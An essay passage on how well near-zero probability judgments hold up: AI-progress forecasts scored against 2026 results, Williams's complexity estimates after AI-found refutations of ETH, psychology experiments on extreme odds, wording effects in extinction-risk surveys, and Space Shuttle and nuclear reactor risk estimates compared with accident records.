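The four results were not independent, because better language models improved performance on all of them. Treating them as independent makes the forecasts look far worse than they do individually, since it implies a joint chance of about one in 32,000 from the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 from the experts'.

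Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 10% chance to very fast progress in language models, and gave each of the four results a 90% chance of arriving in time with fast progress and a 1% chance without it. The overall chance of each result would then be 9.9%, close to the superforecasters' average. If the results were independent, all four would arrive about once in 10,000 cases. Here they would all arrive in 6.6% of cases, or about once in 15, because fast progress would usually bring all of them. The log penalties for the four separate forecasts add up to 9.3, whereas the penalty for a joint forecast of 6.6% is 2.7.

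The forecasters may have linked the results more or less strongly than this. Even so, the four surprises are better evidence that people underestimated the speed of progress in language models than that they misjudge unlikely events in general.

### What the other questions showed

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than the educated members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute used for comparison.

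Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

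The success of the no-change rule gives some support to near-zero judgments. Someone who dismissed every unlikely event in the set would usually have been right, though they would have missed the olympiad gold. But the set is too small for judging probabilities of 1% or less with much confidence. Even if all 38 questions had been about unlikely events and none had happened, by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as about 8%.

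Participants also expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

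The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate. Their lead on the AI questions may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology as well as from their knowledge of AI. Forecasters who took the olympiad result as a reason to expect faster progress in every field would have made the climate forecasts even worse.

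The correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risks was close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-term views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the log penalty will be 4.61 for superforecasters and 2.41 for experts. If he hasn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09, so superforecasters will gain little from their greater confidence.

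### Forecasts scored in October 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts of AI progress from experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several of the panel's forecasts, and some from other sources, with what had happened by October 2026.

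| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% solved (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

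Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. One reason Todd gives is that forecasters misread the trend. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect a gain of two points over the next similar period, which would raise a 10% score to 12%. But if the score is doubling, 10% becomes 20%.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that the effect has not been large. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and so was *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* described, though the scenario's figure for the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 was too low.

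Most of these forecasts were best guesses of a quantity. They show that people expected slower progress, but not how much probability they gave to progress this fast. Someone whose best guess for FrontierMath was 32% might have put the chance of a score above 90% at 10% or at 0.1%.

A clearer case is Todd's forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The forecast's log penalty is therefore 2.66. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, which was reasonable in 2025 but proved wrong within about a year.

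In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey, and their median date for AI solving such a problem was even further off, at about 2054. That is not a near-zero judgment either, since a researcher whose median was 2054 could still have given a few percent to 2026. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the advances in mathematics, which he did in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's phrase does imply a probability near zero, but we remember it because it turned out to be wrong.

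Scoring these forecasts early also makes them look worse. As with claims that something will "never" happen, a near-zero forecast can be counted as a miss as soon as the event happens, but it can't be counted as a success until its deadline passes. FrontierMath and Navier–Stokes are real misses, but a fair count would have to wait until all the forecasts made at the same time have come due.

### Williams's probabilities for unproved theorems

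Theoretical computer scientists rarely put numbers on their beliefs about open problems. Ryan Williams did so in a paper called *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, and Seto, in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, reproduces the list. Three of its best-known entries concern how hard it is to solve certain problems:

- P ≠ NP, to which Williams gave 80%, holds that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't find one quickly.
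- The Exponential Time Hypothesis, at 70%, holds that there is a constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps when there are *n* variables.
- The strong version, at 25%, holds that no fixed improvement on 2^*n*, such as 2^(0.99*n*), is possible for every length of clause.

In 3-SAT, a computer has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, called clauses, each involving three variables. The strong hypothesis also covers longer clauses. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps. Seto lists four decades of improvements, from 1.839^*n* in 1979 to about 1.307^*n* for the best algorithm that uses random choices. All of these running times are exponential, which made the ordinary hypothesis plausible but could not rule out a different kind of algorithm.

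On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. The algorithm also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, which implies the ordinary one. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs.

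The algorithm makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. An engineer who said in 2018 that nobody would solve large, hard cases of 3-SAT quickly would still be right. The hypothesis failed because it covered all algorithms and arbitrarily large inputs.

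AI has settled at least two other entries on Williams's list. One is a version of the strong hypothesis for computers that can guess, which fails because of the same algorithm. The other is L ≠ RL, the claim that a computer with very little memory can solve more problems if it can make random choices. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI proved this claim false.

| Statement | Williams's probability | Outcome | Log penalty |
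|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | Open | – |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | False | 1.20 |
| Strong version | 25% | False | 0.29 |
| Strong version with guessing | 15% | False | 0.16 |
| L ≠ RL | 5% | False | 0.05 |

Williams's total penalty is about 1.7, compared with 2.8 for someone who answered 50% each time. That is a good result, though one algorithm decided three of the four settled questions. The only near-zero judgment among them, 5% for L ≠ RL, was correct.

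The strong hypothesis was never close to a consensus. Seto had research funding to refute it, but admitted having no real grounds for thinking it false. The ordinary hypothesis had wider support, and Williams's estimate of a 30% chance that it was false now looks better than some colleagues' near-certainty that it was true.

### Does the refutation make P = NP more likely?

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true, P ≠ NP would be true as well. Williams's 80% for P ≠ NP must therefore include the 70% for the hypothesis, which leaves 10% for the case where the hypothesis is false but P still differs from NP. Williams gave P = NP the remaining 20%. The refutation eliminates the 70%, so the chance of P ≠ NP becomes

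10% / (10% + 20%) = 33%

Taken literally, Williams's list now makes P = NP twice as likely as P ≠ NP. Few complexity theorists would accept that, and Williams need not accept it either. A proof that P = NP would require an enormously faster algorithm than OpenAI's, which is barely fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Computational Complexity also points out that the algorithm gives no improvement for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The calculation is more useful as a check on the original estimates, which gave only 10% to the world we are probably in, where 3-SAT is slightly easier than exponential but still hard.

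Fortnow had objected to Williams's estimate for a different reason. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), he called the 20% for P = NP "nearly 20% too high", which would put the right figure close to zero. He argued that people who cited earlier surprises in the field to cast doubt on the consensus were ignoring the great majority of theorems, which had turned out as expected. He compared their reasoning to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won.

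Fortnow was right about this selection effect, which also makes lists of famous blunders unreliable. His objection was about P versus NP, which remains open, so the refutation does not prove him wrong. But he also argued that the field had seen no major surprises since the early 1990s, and that is no longer true. A long period without surprises was weak evidence about what would happen once AI began searching for proofs in a new way.

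Fortnow's co-author on the blog, Bill Gasarch, fared worse in October. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints notes that Gasarch wrote about two years earlier on why experts believed three conjectures. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The other two held that no algorithm could find three numbers in a list that add up to zero in substantially fewer than *n*² steps, or find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in substantially fewer than *n*³ steps. Gasarch's main evidence was that many people had tried and failed. This closely resembles Newcomb's argument about flight, and Gasarch said at the time that it was not mathematical evidence.

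Anthropic's AI found algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Judging by the exponent alone, the first saves less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers. This was still enough to refute the conjectures, which ruled out any fixed improvement in the exponent, however small. Someone who had given a near-zero probability to a large improvement, say to *n*^1.5, would not yet have been proved wrong.

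### How many open problems AI solved

Counting only the surprises would repeat the mistake that Fortnow described, but in one case the total number of attempts is also known. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so the model solved roughly 9% of them. A forecaster who gave each problem a 1% chance of being solved in such an attempt would have expected about 40 solutions. The attempts were not independent, because they all used the same model, but the error is large enough to show that 1% would have been much too low.

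This rate measures how often AI settled a question, not how often experts had the wrong answer. Many of the results confirmed what specialists believed and were surprising mainly because they came so soon. For example, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting in January 2026 that a proof would take another 10 to 20 years. A forecaster could have correctly believed the conjecture and still given a proof that year almost no chance.

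The results settled so far may also make beliefs about hardness look less reliable than they are. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity that one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, while proving it hard requires ruling out every possible algorithm. Wrong beliefs about hardness therefore tend to be refuted sooner than correct ones can be confirmed.

AI has begun to reduce this imbalance. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. OpenAI also proved that its own method of multiplying matrices, which takes about *n*^2.25 steps, is essentially the best possible in a standard model of computation. Gasarch had thought that someone might improve the method, or that a few weeks without improvement might suggest it was optimal. "It never occurred to me" that anyone would prove it optimal, he admits in Computational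 Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

Williams's most confident estimates are still untested. Williams gave 97% to NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which says that some very hard problems have no small circuits, and so 3% to the opposite. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's October results did not include this problem or P versus NP. Experts have long been very confident that P ≠ NP. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, agreed with Aaronson's remark that other sciences would by now have declared it a law of nature. But unlike the conservation of energy, which supports the dismissal of perpetual motion, P ≠ NP is not backed by experiments that test every possible method. The failed attempts to find a fast algorithm have used only methods that people or AI systems have thought of so far.

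## Experiments on extreme confidence and on the wording of questions

It can take decades to check a technology forecast, but psychologists can test extreme confidence quickly by asking questions whose answers they already know. In one well-known experiment, people who gave odds of a million to one that they were right were wrong about one time in ten. In surveys about rare events, people have made the opposite error, giving probabilities far above the true rate.

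### Odds of a million to one

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and asked how likely their answers were to be right. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70–85% of the time, depending on the question format. Some formats also let people give a statement a 0% chance of being true, and roughly 20–30% of the statements they rated this way were true.

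People may say "100%" when they only mean "pretty sure", so the next experiment asked for odds, which have no upper limit. Sixty-six participants each saw 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they picked the cause they thought killed more Americans each year and stated the odds that they were right.

When a question has only two possible answers, someone who is nearly certain of one is giving the other a probability near zero. Odds of *k* to 1 on leukaemia imply a probability of 1/(*k* + 1) for drowning, so odds of 1,000 to 1 imply about 0.1%. The table presents the results in this form.

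| Odds given | Implied chance that the other answer was right | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 47% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 34% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 10% |

Participants' odds were reasonable up to about 3 to 1. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, the answer they had rejected was right 27 times as often as those odds implied, and at a million to one it was right about 100,000 times as often. Participants gave odds of 1,000 to 1 or more for nearly a quarter of their answers, so such overconfidence was not rare.

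People who gave odds of a million to one were wrong less often than people who gave 100 to 1, a difference that Tetlock's coarser scale could not have shown. But the implied chance of error fell by a factor of 10,000 between those two levels, while the actual error rate fell by a factor of less than three.

Because the participants might not have understood odds, Fischhoff and colleagues gave another group a twenty-minute lecture on the subject, with a chart that converted odds to probabilities. This group used extreme odds less often but was still overconfident when it did. When its members gave odds of 1,000 to 1, their accuracy justified only about 5 to 1.

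The researchers also offered a bet on all the answers to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. For each such answer, the participant would draw a chip from a bag containing 100 white chips and 2 red ones. The experimenter would pay a dollar for each red chip, and the participant would pay a dollar for each wrong answer. The odds against drawing a red chip were 50 to 1, so anyone whose odds were accurate would at least break even on average. In a hypothetical version, 39 of 42 people said they would play. When the researchers offered to play for money, 13 of 19 agreed, but they had got 12% of the answers they were betting on wrong. Someone with 50 such answers could expect to receive about $1 and pay $6. All 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had collected their winnings. The stakes were small, but the bets suggest that people believed the odds they had given.

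### Difficulty, feedback and trick questions

In 1982 Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research on calibration up to 1980 in *Calibration of Probabilities*. According to the summary of an earlier version, reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), people are overconfident in most tasks, and more so in harder ones. For example, when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, they were right 53% of the time but their confidence averaged 68%. On easy tests, where people get more than about 80% of the answers right, they are often underconfident.

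The review also covers experiments in which people gave a low and a high estimate of a quantity, such as the length of a river. They thought the true value had only a 1% chance of being below the low estimate and a 1% chance of being above the high one. If they were right, 2% of the true values would have fallen outside the range, but 20% to 50% did. Outcomes to which people gave a near-zero probability therefore happened 10 to 25 times as often as they expected.

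Weather forecasters were the main exception. They were well calibrated when they gave the chance of rain, and some data suggested that their temperature ranges were not too narrow either. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, and that all three groups regularly learn how their judgments turned out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts, in which the forecasts of large groups also generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

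Practice on one kind of question may not help with another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people up to eleven training sessions with detailed feedback. Their calibration improved, mostly after the first session, although about a third of the participants had needed no training on some tasks. The improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A physicist who is well calibrated about the results of next week's experiments may therefore still be overconfident when predicting that a technology won't be built within fifty years.

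A common objection to the laboratory results is that the researchers chose trick questions. In the study of causes of death, about 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that murder killed more Americans than suicide, although suicide killed more. Newspapers report murders much more often, so the rule of thumb that things we hear about often are common leads people towards the wrong answer. The rule may work quite well in everyday life, but a test made up largely of exceptions to such rules would make sensible people look badly overconfident.

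In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting drew large West German cities at random and asked people which city in each pair had more inhabitants. Participants were 71% confident on average and got 72% right. On general-knowledge questions that had not been sampled at random, the same people were 67% confident on average but got only 53% right. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson pooled many such experiments and found average overconfidence of about nine percentage points on selected questions and one point on randomly sampled ones.

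Choosing questions at random does not always remove overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which state had the higher high-school graduation rate. People were 66% confident on average but right half the time, perhaps because they relied on vivid impressions of each state that had little to do with graduation rates.

These experiments mostly concern average confidence, so they do not settle whether trick questions explain the errors at extreme odds, but a rough calculation can help. The 106 pairs came from a list of 41 causes of death, which can form 820 pairs. Suppose the researchers had picked the 106 most misleading pairs, and that all 66 participants would have given odds of a million to one on each of the other 714 and been right every time. That would add about 47,000 correct answers to the 157 answers that actually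 received those odds, about 16 of which were wrong. The error rate would then be about 0.03%, still more than 300 times the rate those odds imply. Under an equally generous assumption, the error rate at 100 to 1 would fall to about 0.7%, slightly below the implied rate. The choice of pairs therefore can't explain the errors at a million to one. It could explain those at 100 to 1, but only if people would have been extremely confident about all the other pairs.

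The rejected answers, like the outcomes in Tetlock's questions, started with a much higher chance than most proposed inventions do, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to all near-zero judgments. The experiments are better evidence about what extreme numbers mean. Someone who says "a million to one" from memory or intuition is mostly expressing a strong feeling of certainty, and a listener has little reason to treat it as a thousand times stronger than "a thousand to one".

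### Overestimating rare events

When people estimate how common something rare is, they often guess too high rather than too low. In 1978 Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants greatly overestimated rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as stroke. Their estimates also depended on which example they were given first. Participants told that electrocution killed about 1,000 people a year generally gave lower estimates for the other causes than those told that car accidents killed about 50,000.

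Gamblers seem to make a similar mistake even with money at stake. Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers (2010) found that Americans who bet on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of their stakes, compared with 23% for bets on horses picked at random. This means that horses at 100 to 1 won only about half as often as they would have needed to for bets on them to match the return on random bets. Snowberg and Wolfers concluded that misjudged probabilities explained the pattern better than gamblers' enjoyment of a small chance of a big win.

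In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in people's judgments can produce both these results and those of the experiments on extreme confidence, even though the two may seem to contradict each other. Suppose 500 events each have a 0.1% chance of happening and another 500 each have a 10% chance. Forecasters know that these are the only two possible probabilities, but they give a fifth of the events in each group the other group's probability.

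| | Forecasters say 0.1% | Forecasters say 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True chance 0.1% | 400 events | 100 events |
| True chance 10% | 100 events | 400 events |

Of the 500 events that forecasters put at 0.1%, about 10 (2.1%) will happen, which looks like severe overconfidence. But the average forecast for the 500 events that really have a 0.1% chance is also 2.1%, which looks like severe overestimation. Both results come from the same forecasts, grouped first by the forecast probability and then by the true probability.

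The first grouping matters more to someone who hears a forecast of 0.1% and doesn't know the true chance. They should expect a rate above 0.1%, but how far above depends on how often the forecaster makes mistakes and how many likelier events could be mistaken for rare ones.

The answer scale can also push estimates up. In one experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people read about medicines whose side effects had a likelihood of 0.1% or 0.01% and then rated their own risk. The scale accepted only whole percentages, so the lowest answer above zero was at least ten times too high. Rewording the question sometimes lowers estimates. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people in some cases gave lower figures when asked on how many slopes or days out of 100 an avalanche would occur than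 when asked for a percentage chance.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect of wording in a survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. It asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than the first survey's medians by factors of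 750,000 and 600,000, respectively. For a world population of eight billion, the median chance of extinction implies 400 million expected deaths in the first survey and about 530 in the second.

The two surveys differed both in format and in whether they showed examples. For total extinction risk, results are available for only two of the four combinations of format and examples, so the two effects can't be separated.

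| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | No data |
| "1 in X" | No data | 1 in 15 million |

The examples alone could explain the difference, or the format alone could, or people might respond strongly only when given both. Participants had also answered the question before, so some may have changed their minds after more thought or guessed that the researchers wanted a different number. Randomly assigning new participants to the four versions would separate the effects of format and examples. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about what such a test would show. One expected the "1 in X" format to lower estimates even with very few examples, because people use odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another thought the list of very unlikely events was the more obvious cause.

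Some evidence suggests that the examples mattered. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a later survey that left out the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they could think of, in which case their answers depended more on the list than on their beliefs.

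The format may also have contributed, because the same risk can seem larger as "1 in X". *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people who read a probability in this form perceived a risk about 30 percentage points higher than people who read it as a percentage. Someone who thinks of extinction as a tiny risk might write 0.1% but find "1 in 1,000" alarming and choose a larger X. However, the experiment did not test risks below 0.1%, and the effect seemed to shrink as the risk got smaller. Format alone is unlikely to lower an estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand.

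Neither answer is a trustworthy estimate of the risk. People who say 5% may mean only that extinction is unlikely. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked by an interviewer about the chance of AI causing extinction, she described herself as an optimist and then put it at about 15%. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that human extinction by 2100 is less likely than a random newborn becoming US president. Few people could give reasons for a number that precise, and the same sample had given a very different one earlier.

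The institute did not repeat the experiment with the tournament's participants, who had answered in percentages. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected wording to affect them less, since most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If wording changed superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 750, instead of the 750,000 seen in the public, their 1% would become about 1 in 75,000.

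### Later experiments on small probabilities

The institute has since made small probabilities a separate research topic. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the true chances. It also wanted to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

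By September 2024 a team led by Pavel Atanasov had started a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers, but the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and did not yet know whether the difference would last. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports a separate experiment with 1,147 participants that compared asking for the probability of an outcome with asking for points in a range of possible values. The comparison is useful for designing tournaments, but it does not address whether people can tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

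Karger tried using a comparison event with the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised the estimate and made it much more accurate, so comparison events do not always lead people to give tiny numbers. Karger added that nobody knew whether they would help on average.

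Data on past deaths can answer a question about the risk of dying from a bee sting, but nobody has comparable data on human extinction. Karger suggests working up to extinction through questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past deaths are still a useful guide to that question, but a forecaster also has to judge how much technology will have changed the risk.

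## Engineers' failure probabilities compared with accident records

Engineers often calculate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Unlike estimates of human extinction, their figures can be checked against accident records once the machine is in service. NASA managers' figure for the Space Shuttle was more than a thousand times too low. The best-known calculation for nuclear reactors was perhaps four to ten times too low, and airliners' accident rates have come closer to their targets.

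### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked through a seal in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in almost 300 years of daily launches.

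The space shuttle fleet flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 (NASA, *The Space Shuttle*). It lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003, when hot gas entered a hole in Columbia's left wing on the way home (NASA, *Shuttle Fleet Left Mark in Space, Hearts*). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists two early risk analyses. One put the risk at 1 in 35, and the other put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The table shows how well each figure fits the record if flights are independent and the risk is constant.

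| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (early analysis) | 0.14 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 (early analysis) | 3.9 | 90% |

Feynman collected the engineers' figure after Challenger, so the accident may have raised it. The 110 later flights are a fairer test. The engineers' figure implies a 67% chance of at least one loss in those flights, while management's implies about 0.1%.

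Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of experience to calculate in hindsight how risky the Shuttle had been at different times. Benjamin and colleagues give its result for the first flight as 1 in 12. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and dropped greatly only after NASA had learned from accidents what to fix. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then hit the Shuttle.

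A safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24, but management did not base its figure on failure counts. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each Shuttle needed two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that this could mean either that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

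The boosters had also shown signs of trouble. An incident chart in Johnson (2012), *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists problems with their seals on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger. On one flight, gas had eroded a seal to a third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a new bridge carries its normal load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor.

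### How a fault tree produces a small number

In the 1950s and 1960s American reactor experts also relied largely on judgment. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), a 1957 poll of experts put the chance of a major accident at around 1 in a million per reactor per year. The government did not publish either of two attempts to improve on this estimate in the 1960s, one of which gave 1 in 500 and the other between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion.

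Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of about 60 people in a three-year calculation of the chance that a reactor's core would melt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put that chance at 1 in 20,000 per year, 50 times higher than the experts' usual estimate of 1 in a million.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. If any one of several faults could cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. If several faults must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

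Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the core melts only if three emergency pumps all fail. If each pump fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, the chance of a melted core is

1/1,000 × (1/100)³ = 1 in a billion per year

A single cause, such as a flood or a shared manufacturing defect, can disable all three pumps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one in ten pump failures is of this kind, the chance of losing all three pumps is about 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. The chance of a melted core is then about one in a million per year, a thousand times higher than before. Adding a fourth pump would make the estimate that assumes independent failures a hundred times smaller but barely change this one.

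Manufacturers sometimes ignored the possibility that a single defect could cause several failures at once. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes how General Electric claimed in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year. The company reasoned that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, and its figure assumed that they would fail independently. It later put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion, which Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, called "nonsense". Other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and Wellock notes that a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

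The clearest example came at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators. Raju shows that if each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, exactly 12 would fail together about once in 85 billion years.

Rasmussen's team did consider common causes, and found that they, along with small leaks and human error, contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators. The team admitted that it could not prove it had included every kind of accident, but thought it "unlikely" that it had missed an important one. Critics attacked the data and calculations, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the overall risk estimates. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March restored much of the study's reputation, because it followed from the kinds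 of weaknesses the team had identified. A fault tree can evidently help engineers find weak points even when its overall risk estimate is unreliable.

### How many reactor cores have melted?

The world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. At Rasmussen's rate, about 0.8 core melts would have occurred in that time. The actual number depends on which accidents count as core melts.

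| Accidents included | Count | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 24 |
| The same, counting Fukushima's three reactors separately | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 900 |
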